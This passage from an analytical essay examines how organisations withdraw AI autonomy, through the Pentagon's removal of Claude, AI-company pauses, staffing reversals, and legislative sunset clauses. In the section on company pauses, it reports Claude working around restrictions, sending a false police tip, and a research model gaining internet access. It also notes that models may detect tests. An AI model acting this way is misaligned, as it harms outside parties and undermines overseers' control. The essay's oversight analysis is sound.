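Jedlička argues from a sociological point of view that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as public resistance and political conflict. In Jedlička's view, a society that slid towards disaster without serious opposition would be unlike most of history. People might also react in anticipation of powerful AI, before it arrived, and the resulting upheaval could change how AI develops.

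The timing of such a reaction would matter because withdrawal will be much harder once people have lost their jobs or influence. People who object earlier, because they expect to lose control, may act while withdrawal is still easy. Jedlička does not predict which will happen, and includes lock-in among the social forces that could shape the outcome.

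## What has happened when AI access or autonomy was taken back?

The thresholds for the invoice agent come from invented figures. Real withdrawals show which costs arise and who pays them. The best-documented large case is the US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026, which took just over seven months. The department changed vendors and kept delegating the work to AI, so it withdrew only one of the four things an organisation can take back. AI companies have cut off access to their own models much faster, and two financial firms brought people back after automating customer service.

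### The order to remove Claude

In late 2024, Claude became the first leading AI model to run on the US military's classified networks, through a partnership between Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis software company Palantir. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing rules already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared.

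After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that the military would stop using its products within six months. The US government had never before applied this label to an American company. The formal designation followed on 5 March. The next day, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove the products within 180 days. Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they no longer used the products on defence work.

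Davies could exempt a unit if it showed that its work was critical to a mission, directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, and if it submitted a plan for reducing the risk (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). But she also told officials to remove Claude first from the systems behind the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. The operators of those systems could make some of the strongest cases for keeping it.

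Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second, almost identical memo from Davies that restarted the 180 days, extending the deadline by 27 days.

| Instruction | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September |
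| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors, 9 July | 1 September |

Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force didn't issue its version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The research laboratory notified contractors 98 days into the second 180-day period, although some had heard earlier. The notice gave them 54 days to remove everything, because the laboratory had set its deadline four weeks early to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

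Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Anthropic. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. Even open-source code might have come from Anthropic. Turner expected many requests for exemptions.

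Some small companies cut back sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups in one investor's portfolio reduced their use of Claude for defence work within about a week of the ban and began replacing it. They depended heavily on defence contracts, so losing those contracts would have hurt them more than giving up Claude.

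### What people had built around the model

Claude had little freedom to act in most of this work. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said it was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled parts of the classified network and had no connection to weapons. A source told CBS News that its main task was to search large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and point out patterns. This is roughly level 1 or 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

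In March, Air Force Times reported that Pentagon programmers widely used Claude Code and that developers had created agents to sift through large amounts of data. The developers would lose these agents if they switched to another company's tools.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. The software around the model was harder to change. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps militaries analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as connect it to a different model.

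The replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon took months.

Experienced users also lost what they had learned about Claude's mistakes. Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines, and worried that it would increase for a while after the switch. Someone who knew where Claude often went wrong might keep checking for those errors and miss the different ones its replacement made. The heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows, were most at risk. An organisation can easily overlook this effect of withdrawal, because its staff remain competent at their jobs but have to relearn when to distrust the tool.

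### Why staff delayed

Many people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. An IT contractor told Air Force Times that the department's career technology staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model available and said that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official called the change wasteful but said colleagues were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

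Some employees "slow-rolled" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Each new workflow made Claude harder to remove later. Facebook avoided this problem by not letting developers build new apps on its old interface during the transition year.

Delay could also make financial sense. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Suppose removing Claude costs an agency $1 million and there is a 40% chance that the government lifts the ban first. Removing it immediately would then waste $400,000 on average. Waiting is cheaper if the delay itself adds less than $400,000 in expected costs. Dixit's firm puts off leaving a market for the same reason. Across the department, these delays caused work to pile up towards the deadline.

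Contractors faced a similar choice between moving fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The second option meant more work, but they had a reason to consider it. If Anthropic won its legal dispute, a judge might require agencies and contractors to undo much of what they had done.

Some work returned to people. An official told Air Force Times that staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, a task Claude had done for them. They could still do this work without Claude, but more slowly. Saunders said the change reduced productivity as well as cost money.

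### Did the change go smoothly?

By 10 September about 90% of the work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and the transition had "been great". Michael added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

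The department had completely stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report from that day relayed by Ferreira (2026) in *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*. That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and about five weeks after the original target. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI had caused no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the new suppliers as xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that anyone can download and run.

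Former service members and contractors also told the BBC that people were still actively using Claude to analyse data in the week before the announcement, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). This does not directly contradict Michael's statement that about a tenth of the work remained. But that tenth may have included the systems that were hardest to change, so the 90% figure may overstate how much of the effort was over.

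Michael and Sankar also had reasons to describe the change as easy. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models. Sankar's statement is about military operations, which can continue without interruption while developers rebuild their workflows and other staff go back to Excel. The anonymous critics were biased too, since many preferred Claude.

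The department still finished far sooner than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. It may have hurried the approvals, since it had set the deadline itself. OpenAI also said within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February that it had signed an agreement to supply the classified networks, so preparations could start almost at once. The fallback for most of the work was therefore another company's model, and the department kept adding more models. At the end of August it put Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its general AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

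Returning the work to people would have been much harder. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours with AI. By those figures, doing it every working day without AI would take about 500 people. Sankar was promoting a product, and the time saved comes from Maven as a whole, not from Claude alone. But even if only about 250 people were needed, the department could not have found and trained them in six months while fighting a war with Iran.

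The Pentagon case therefore shows how hard it can be to replace a vendor, but not how hard it would be to withdraw AI from the work, because AI-assisted targeting continued throughout. The limits on autonomy may have loosened, because the department had removed the supplier that refused to support fully autonomous weapons. According to Scientific American, OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

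One official complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil, saying that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal's restrictions, which prevented users from building agents or connecting the AI to their email, rather than the choice of model. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that less autonomy could make work much slower, and a department used to the faster way of working would find it hard to give up.

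The legal dispute also concerned the power to withdraw. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority was worried that the department depended on a supplier whose restrictions could interrupt its work.

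Anthropic calls the designation retaliation for its views and says it has cost the company billions of dollars in business. In a parallel case, a federal judge in San Francisco agreed that the Pentagon had retaliated. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the security justification was a pretext, according to Vincent's DefenseScoop article on their brief (2026). If they are right, the case is also a poor guide to how an organisation behaves when it withdraws an AI system because of evidence that it is dangerous, since staff might resist less if they believed the system was unsafe.

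### Pauses and internet bans inside AI companies

AI companies have acted faster when their own models misbehaved. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

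Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension applied to every model under test, whatever its record. As with the stolen Drift tokens, discovering the problem took far longer than cutting off access. Philadelphia's police complained that two months had passed before Anthropic detected and reported the false tip.

The suspension protects other people's websites from Anthropic's models, but it also deprives safety researchers of some information about how the models behave in the world. A tester can give a model copies of websites instead of live ones, but a copy may lack the feature that leads to trouble on the real site, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested.

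OpenAI paused some of its AI work twice in two months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries actions and software rewards the successful ones. At the time, it was preparing to rewrite its safety rules after a breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

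The pauses ended, but some restrictions stayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the new arrangements. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. It must also complete a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

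Stopping has drawbacks even when it can be done quickly. In September, the main one was an 11-day delay to a leading developer's most important research, during which rivals could continue. The developer accepted that delay alone, without waiting for an agreement like the common limits its chief scientist later proposed. Competitive pressure evidently leaves room for short pauses, at least when a company has just had an alarming incident.

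Stopping was also easier than it would have been for a product on sale. Engineers can save a copy of a model during training and resume from it later, so a pause delays the work without destroying it. OpenAI could wait because it had no customers to negotiate with who had built software on the training run, and it didn't need to rehire people to train the model by hand. The invoice company cannot wait, because its suppliers still expect to be paid on time.

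The continuing internet ban provides stronger evidence than the pauses do that a company can reverse an increase in an AI system's freedom. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the ban reduces the models' agency but not necessarily their autonomy. OpenAI imposed the ban but kept the training.

### The dispute about Amazon

Amazon did not restore human approval after a series of failures in its online shops, although internal documents listed changes made with generative AI among the causes. The Financial Times obtained the documents in March 2026. Earlier that month, more than 22,000 people had reported problems with Amazon's website and app. The documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems.

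The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* states as fact that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied having such a requirement, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. Amazon described the meeting about the failures as a regular weekly review.

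Both accounts may be partly true. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shops' technology, told staff by email that the meeting would help introduce new safeguards, including the senior approvals. Managers could have proposed the rule and then dropped or narrowed it. Amazon also had a commercial reason to play down AI's role, since it sells AI coding tools and had planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Without firmer evidence, the case cannot count as a withdrawal of autonomy.

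The reported rule does show why such a withdrawal would take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose 40 junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 50 hours a day, or full-time work for more than six senior engineers. If the AI then helps the junior engineers produce 25% more changes, the company would need almost eight.

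A company under pressure could shorten the reviews to three minutes each, which would cut the total to ten hours. But the senior engineers might then approve changes as automatically as Claude Code users approve permission prompts. Amazon had also cut 16,000 jobs in January. If a company loses experienced engineers while its AI tools increase the amount of code, fewer people can review changes meaningfully when something goes wrong.

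### Two firms that brought people back

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and done work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, so that anyone who wanted to speak to a human could.

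Klarna kept the assistant when it hired new staff, though many commentators described the hiring as a retreat from AI. Later in 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents, about a fifth more than at launch. The new staff gave dissatisfied customers another way to get help, but the assistant still answered most questions alone. Klarna had rebuilt part of its human fallback without withdrawing much of the assistant's autonomy.

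The Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course sooner. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

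In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It accepted that it had not considered everything relevant to the business and that it still needed the 45 jobs. The affected employees could stay in their roles, move to other work at the bank or leave.

The bank had an much easier time than Klarna because it corrected its mistake within weeks, when the employees still knew the work and many could carry on. Klarna waited 15 months after announcing the assistant's success, and had to find new people and organise a new way for them to work. Hiring and training costs also grow with time in the invoice example. The bank's early correction depended on the union, which knew the actual number of calls from staff and could take the complaint to a tribunal.

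Both companies reversed staffing decisions because of poor service or a wrong forecast, not because an AI system was dangerous. They could add people gradually while the software kept running. A bank that had to switch off its voice bot overnight because of a security flaw would need enough staff to answer every call the next morning, and 45 people might be far too few.

### How the cases compare

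AI autonomy or access clearly fell only at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company giving the order also ran the affected systems and could accept the delay. Organisations that needed the work to continue every day usually switched to another model or added people alongside the AI. These are only a handful of cases that became public, so they can't show how often withdrawal succeeds. Companies have little reason to announce that they restored an approval step, or that they wanted to but found it too expensive.

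| Case | Who decided | Who depended on the AI | Fallback | How long it took | Did autonomy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon removes Claude, 2026 | The defense secretary | Military staff, Palantir and other contractors | Models from other companies; Excel for some tasks | 220 days from announcement to reported end | No. Other models took over the work |
| Anthropic suspends internet access in internal evaluations, October 2026 | Anthropic | Its own researchers | Tests without the live internet | About two months to detect and report the false police tip; a company order then ended access | Yes, in access to the internet |
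| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | OpenAI | Its own researchers | Waiting | Two weeks | Only during the pause |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Its own researchers | Waiting | 11 days | Yes. Training resumed, but without live internet access |
| Amazon reportedly requires senior approval of AI-assisted code, March 2026 | Amazon managers, according to the Financial Times; Amazon denies the rule | Junior and mid-level engineers | Review by senior engineers | Unclear | Unproven |
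| Klarna recruits customer service staff, 2025 | The chief executive | Customers and the service department | Newly recruited people | 15 months from announcing the assistant's results to announcing the recruitment | Very little. The assistant's workload grew |
| Commonwealth Bank reverses 45 job cuts, 2025 | The bank, after a union challenge | Callers and the remaining staff | Employees who still knew the work | A few weeks | No clear change. The bank reversed the job cuts, not the use of the bot |

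## Can sunset clauses make autonomy expire in practice?

An AI agent normally keeps its autonomy until someone takes it away. Under a sunset clause, that autonomy ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so it lapses even if people are busy, undecided or unable to agree. Legislatures have used such clauses for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what an expiry date can do for AI autonomy.

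### What an expiry date changes

Suppose the invoice company lets its agent pay bills under $5,000 without approval, but only for one year. If nobody renews the permission, it expires. A manager who doubts the agent no longer has to start an argument with colleagues who like it, because those colleagues have to ask for an extension.

The company can also demand evidence before it agrees. Texas has applied this idea to its state agencies since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law gives an agency an end date, typically 12 years away. The agency first reports on its own performance. The commission's staff then investigate, starting with whether the state still needs the agency, and invite public comment on the agency's claims. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

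People who expect a permission to end may also rely on it less. A supplier is less likely to rebuild its billing software around an agent that might stop accepting invoices next year, and the company using the agent has a reason to keep a clerk practiced at processing them. This would make the permission easier to withdraw, but only if everyone believes it will end on the stated date.

If sunset clauses don't make autonomy expire in practice, the cost of withdrawing it grows as it would without them. Hysteresis still applies at renewal, even though renewal may look like a new decision to grant autonomy. At the end of a two-year term, the invoice company would renew an agent it expected to cause $13,000 of harm a month, although it would refuse to install the same agent for the first time.

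### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), and then renewed it several times. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. Some targets communicate with Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. Legislators from both parties have tried for almost two decades to change that.

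The last long renewal ran out on 20 April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The surveillance court approves the programme for another year |
| 17 April | After five-year and 18-month renewals fail in the House, Congress grants ten more days, to 30 April |
| 29 April | The House passes a three-year renewal, with an unrelated ban on a government digital currency attached |
| 30 April | The Senate refuses that bill, and Congress passes a second extension, described as 45 days, to 12 June |
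| 11 June | The House votes down another short extension |
| 12 June | Section 702 expires |

The two extensions gave Congress less than eight weeks in total, and CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such delays a ritual. The disagreement in April was mainly about warrants, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). By June, Democrats also objected to Bill Pulte, President Trump's temporary choice to run the intelligence agencies, and refused to support renewal while he was in charge. Five days after the law expired, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

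Yet the surveillance continued, because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until their own expiry dates. The approval of March 2026 therefore lasts until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that phone and internet companies must still obey these orders, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they don't. Nobody had tested this in court by mid-July, but in 2008 the surveillance court accepted similar wording when an earlier law expired.

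The clause removed most of the pressure to meet the deadline. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that roughly 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the programme. But a month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found legislators in no hurry, and one described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". In November the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that senior Democrats wanted to do so before the newly elected members arrived. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

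The harder deadline is therefore in March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If each application took ten hours of staff time, 350,000 would take 3.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,750 people. Many targets would presumably not meet the standard. Preparation began late. Two committee chairmen wrote to the administration on 6 June, only six days before the law expired, to ask which targets it might lose and how else it could watch them.

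The deadline did give critics of the programme some leverage. Senator Ron Wyden held up the second extension until colleagues agreed to request publication of the surveillance court's March opinion. They expected it to be published within 15 days, but more than seven weeks later the Congressional Research Service could find no published version.

The court's yearly review may have achieved more. The government must submit its procedures for targeting people and searching their messages for approval, and the judges can order changes. Wyden said that the court had found major compliance problems, and CyberScoop reports that its ruling blocked certain tools for analysing communications and that the Justice Department is appealing. The opinion is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much the ruling restricts. Still, the judges had evidence and could narrow the programme without ending it, whereas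 Congress spent the spring voting on how long to continue it.

### Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, expired more completely. It let the FBI obtain court orders for "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence investigation, such as business records. Congress first set it to expire in 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight later expiry dates, some only months apart. In 2015 a dispute over mass collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed, caused the section to lapse for one day before Congress renewed it with new limits.

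According to EFF, a digital rights group, the House passed another three-year renewal in March 2020, but the two chambers never agreed on a single text. The section lapsed on 15 March, and Congress had not renewed it a year later.

Investigators kept some of their power after the section lapsed. They could still use it in investigations that were already open, or in new ones about earlier events. The New York Times pointed out that the FBI keeps open-ended investigations into groups such as Al Qaeda and into Russian and Chinese spies. For everything else, the law reverted to its pre-2001 form, which covers records from transport carriers, hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental firms. The FBI could also sometimes use its powers in criminal cases. The Justice Department complained of "critical gaps", so the fallback was clearly worse than what it replaced, but staff knew how to use it.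 The National Security Agency had already ended the best-known use of the section, its phone-records programme, in 2019.

Both surveillance laws let surveillance already under way continue after they expired. Orders under Section 702 have a final date, even if it is nine months after the law expires. The exception in Section 215 lasts as long as an investigation that began before the law expired, which may be indefinitely. If a company exempted its agent's existing tasks from an expiry date without setting a final date for them, the agent might keep most of its autonomy for years.

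### Tax cuts and video appointments

The 2017 US tax law cut the corporate tax rate permanently but ended most of its cuts for individuals after 2025. Republicans were using a procedure that let the Senate pass the law by a simple majority, provided it did not add to deficits beyond the next ten years. They chose the end date to help meet that condition, not to test whether the cuts worked. In July 2025, before the date arrived, Congress made most of the cuts permanent. Senate Republicans compared the cost with a future in which the cuts continued anyway, which made the extension look almost free.

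When the pandemic started in 2020, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for many more video and phone appointments under temporary rules. Congress has repeatedly extended them. The rules lapsed during the government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again on 30 January 2026. Four days later, a new law extended them to the end of 2027, as Medical Economics' *What changed in Medicare telehealth under the 2026 spending bill* (2026) reports.

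Congress also covered the lapses retroactively. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* notes that the law applied to the short lapse in January. The American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* reports that officials said appointments during the shutdown would be covered too. Practices that stopped video appointments when coverage lapsed lost that income, while those that continued could still be paid. After that, few practices will prepare seriously for coverage to expire in December 2027. One law firm already tells its clients that Medicare's telehealth coverage has become "a core component of modern health care delivery" (Garfunkel Wild's *New Telehealth Update* (2026)).

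### Why some laws lapse and others don't

| Law | What people would lose at once | What they could use instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Very little before March 2027 | A court order for each target | Expired in June 2026; renewal unsettled in November |
| Section 215 | The power to use it in most new investigations | The narrower pre-2001 law and some criminal powers | Expired in March 2020 |
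| Tax cuts for individuals | Lower taxes, from January 2026 | Nothing comparable | Mostly permanent since July 2025 |
| Medicare's telehealth rules | Payment for many remote appointments | Visits in person, or remote care that Medicare doesn't pay for | Lapsed twice, then renewed with back payment |

How soon people would feel the loss explains the results better than dependence alone. Congress let Section 702 expire even though the president's daily briefing relied heavily on it. Both surveillance laws lapsed when little would be lost in the first few months, but millions of people would have noticed within weeks if the tax cuts or telehealth rules had ended. Chance also mattered, because an unpopular appointment and an unrelated currency bill helped block Section 702's renewal.

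These four prominent American cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest what would happen to the invoice agent. Bills fall due every day, so losing the agent would hurt immediately, like losing Medicare payments. The company would probably renew the agent's permission, perhaps after some brief extensions.

Texas has a longer record. Since 1977 the state has carried out 603 reviews and abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. For every 100 reviews, there were about 7 outright abolitions and 9 transfers or mergers. The share of agencies that eventually close may be higher, because the state reviews many of them more than once. Some reviews also cannot end in abolition, including those of nine of the 12 bodies in the 2024–25 round (Sunset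 Advisory Commission, 2025).

Even when an agency expires, its work can continue. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass a bill to continue it, then moved the lottery to another department. In 2023 the legislature had passed all 15 bills that came out of that round of sunset reviews.

The reviews have changed agencies much more often than they have closed them. About 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law. Over two recent sessions, the process ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals, including guard dog trainers. The commission compiles these figures itself and has an interest in looking useful, but the abolished licences are easy to check. If reviews of AI permissions had similar results, agents might often lose some autonomy but would seldom lose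 all of it.

### What legal scholars disagree about

Jacob Gersen argued for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators know little about a new problem, so a law with an end date lets them act now, watch what happens and decide again with better information. Such a law addresses part of Collingridge's dilemma because it delays the lasting decision until people know more.

Rebecca Kysar is much more sceptical. She argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax provisions, and *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that legislators use end dates to hide long-term costs, and that each renewal gives them another chance to collect support from the groups that benefit. The 2017 tax law fits her account well. An AI vendor could similarly offer the invoice company a discount just before each renewal, while the suppliers who suffer from late payments would have no part in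 the decision.

Sofia Ranchordás argued in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that temporary rules suit fast-changing technology but need a proper evaluation before they expire. This narrows the dispute, because the benefits Gersen describes depend on someone gathering the information. Texas pays staff to gather it. When the tax cuts and the telehealth rules came up for renewal, the main question was who would lose money.

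### Six months or two years?

A shorter term helps if the company learns about the harm before withdrawal becomes too expensive. In the invoice example, withdrawing the agent cost $200,000 after one year and $600,000 after two. Suppose it also cost $80,000 after six months and $380,000 after 18. At the same discount rate of 1% a month, a company that expects $13,000 of monthly harm would decide as follows.

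| Months since launch | Withdrawal cost | Monthly harm above which the company withdraws | Decision at $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $80,000 | $10,800 | Withdraw |
| 12 | $200,000 | $12,000 | Withdraw |
| 18 | $380,000 | $13,800 | Renew |
| 24 | $600,000 | $16,000 | Renew |

Stopping the monthly loss of $3,000 has a present value of $300,000, and the cost of withdrawal passes that figure about 15 months after launch. With a 24-month term, the company therefore renews at its only review. Six-month terms give it four reviews in the same period, and it would withdraw at either of the first two. After month 15, more frequent reviews make no difference at this level of harm.

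But the company has to discover the harm first. Suppose all the harm comes from a 2.6% chance each month of a $500,000 fraud. The company then has an 85% chance of reaching its first review without a fraud if the term is six months, and a 53% chance if it is two years. A clean record at that review would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

A renewal rule should therefore require more evidence than an accident-free record. The company could slip 200 forged invoices in among the real ones and count how many the agent pays. It could also have a clerk recheck a random sample of old payments. And it should measure whether the agent's autonomy has become harder to withdraw, for example by having staff process a day's invoices without the agent, because the next renewal will be a real choice only if withdrawal is still practical.

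If such a review costs $5,000, a six-month term costs the company about $830 a month and a 24-month term about $210. Both are small compared with the $10,000 a month the agent saves. Monthly reviews would use up half the saving, and people would probably start approving them without reading, as Claude Code users do with permission prompts.

The agent itself may change before a long term expires. Anthropic took five months to move Claude Code's auto mode from a preview to the default. A company that reviewed its permissions every two years could end up renewing autonomy for a product very different from the one it had tested. It could shorten the term, or add the rule Feng and colleagues propose for their certificates, that approval also lapses when the agent's tools or surroundings change.

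Short terms might also discourage dependence. If suppliers believed that the permission might end after six months, they would keep their old channels open. If that reduced the cost of withdrawal after two years to $150,000, the company would withdraw the agent once the harm passed $11,500, instead of $16,000. But Medicare's doctors have also had short terms, and after repeated renewals they have come to expect another. For suppliers to believe its expiry dates, the company would have to let some permissions lapse, and it would lose part of the agent's benefit while suppliers held back from relying on the agent.

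### Who renews, and for how long?

A manager whose budget gets the $10,000 a month will probably sign the renewal, so someone who would have to answer for a fraud would be a better choice to decide. The suppliers who bear much of the harm could at least submit evidence, as members of the public can in Texas. Requiring two people to agree on renewal would make a lapse more likely. Section 215 ended because both chambers of Congress had to act and couldn't agree on a text.

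That arrangement can also end a useful permission by accident. A review might be late because the auditor is ill, or the company might need the agent during the busiest week of the year. Allowing extensions in emergencies is sensible, but an extension granted without evidence amounts to a renewal. In the example, a six-month extension at the end of the first year raises the withdrawal cost from $200,000 to $380,000, after which the company no longer has a financial reason to withdraw. DigiCert's experience suggests that granting one exception also leads to many more requests.

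A safer rule would allow one extension of a few weeks and require the person who grants it to record why. Until the review was complete, nobody could expand what the agent does, for example by connecting new suppliers or raising the payment limit. Facebook did something similar when it closed its old interface to new apps but gave existing ones a year to leave.

### Ending the permission in steps

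The company also has to decide what happens if nobody renews. If the agent stops abruptly, invoices will go unpaid, so the company will almost certainly renew. Texas lets an abolished agency continue its business for up to a year, which makes abolition less alarming. But a long wind-down that leaves powers intact can remove the urgency, as the transition clause did for Section 702.

A step-down avoids some of this difficulty. At expiry, the agent could keep reading invoices and preparing payments but need a clerk's approval to send money. Suppose the company does this after two years, when full withdrawal would cost $600,000. It still spends $150,000 to hire and train people, but it keeps the suppliers' connections, which would cost $200,000 to rebuild. Late fees and lost customers cost it $90,000 instead of $250,000, for a total of $240,000.

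The clerk's approvals reduce the agent's benefit from $10,000 a month to $4,000 and its harm from $13,000 to $3,000, so the company gains $1,000 a month instead of losing $3,000. That improvement of $4,000 a month is worth $400,000 today, while stepping the agent down costs $240,000. Full withdrawal would cost $600,000 and save only $300,000. At the same date, the company would therefore refuse to switch the agent off but would have good reason to step it down. These figures assume that the clerk reads the payments before approving them.

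### Expiry rules for AI so far

Some existing rules put an end date on approvals of AI systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, the certificates that outside assessors issue for certain high-risk systems last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the maker needs a new assessment to extend them. Withdrawing autonomy could become much harder within that time, since the invoice agent's withdrawal cost rose thirtyfold in two years. The certificate also concerns whether the maker may sell the system, so it would not limit what a customer later lets it do alone.

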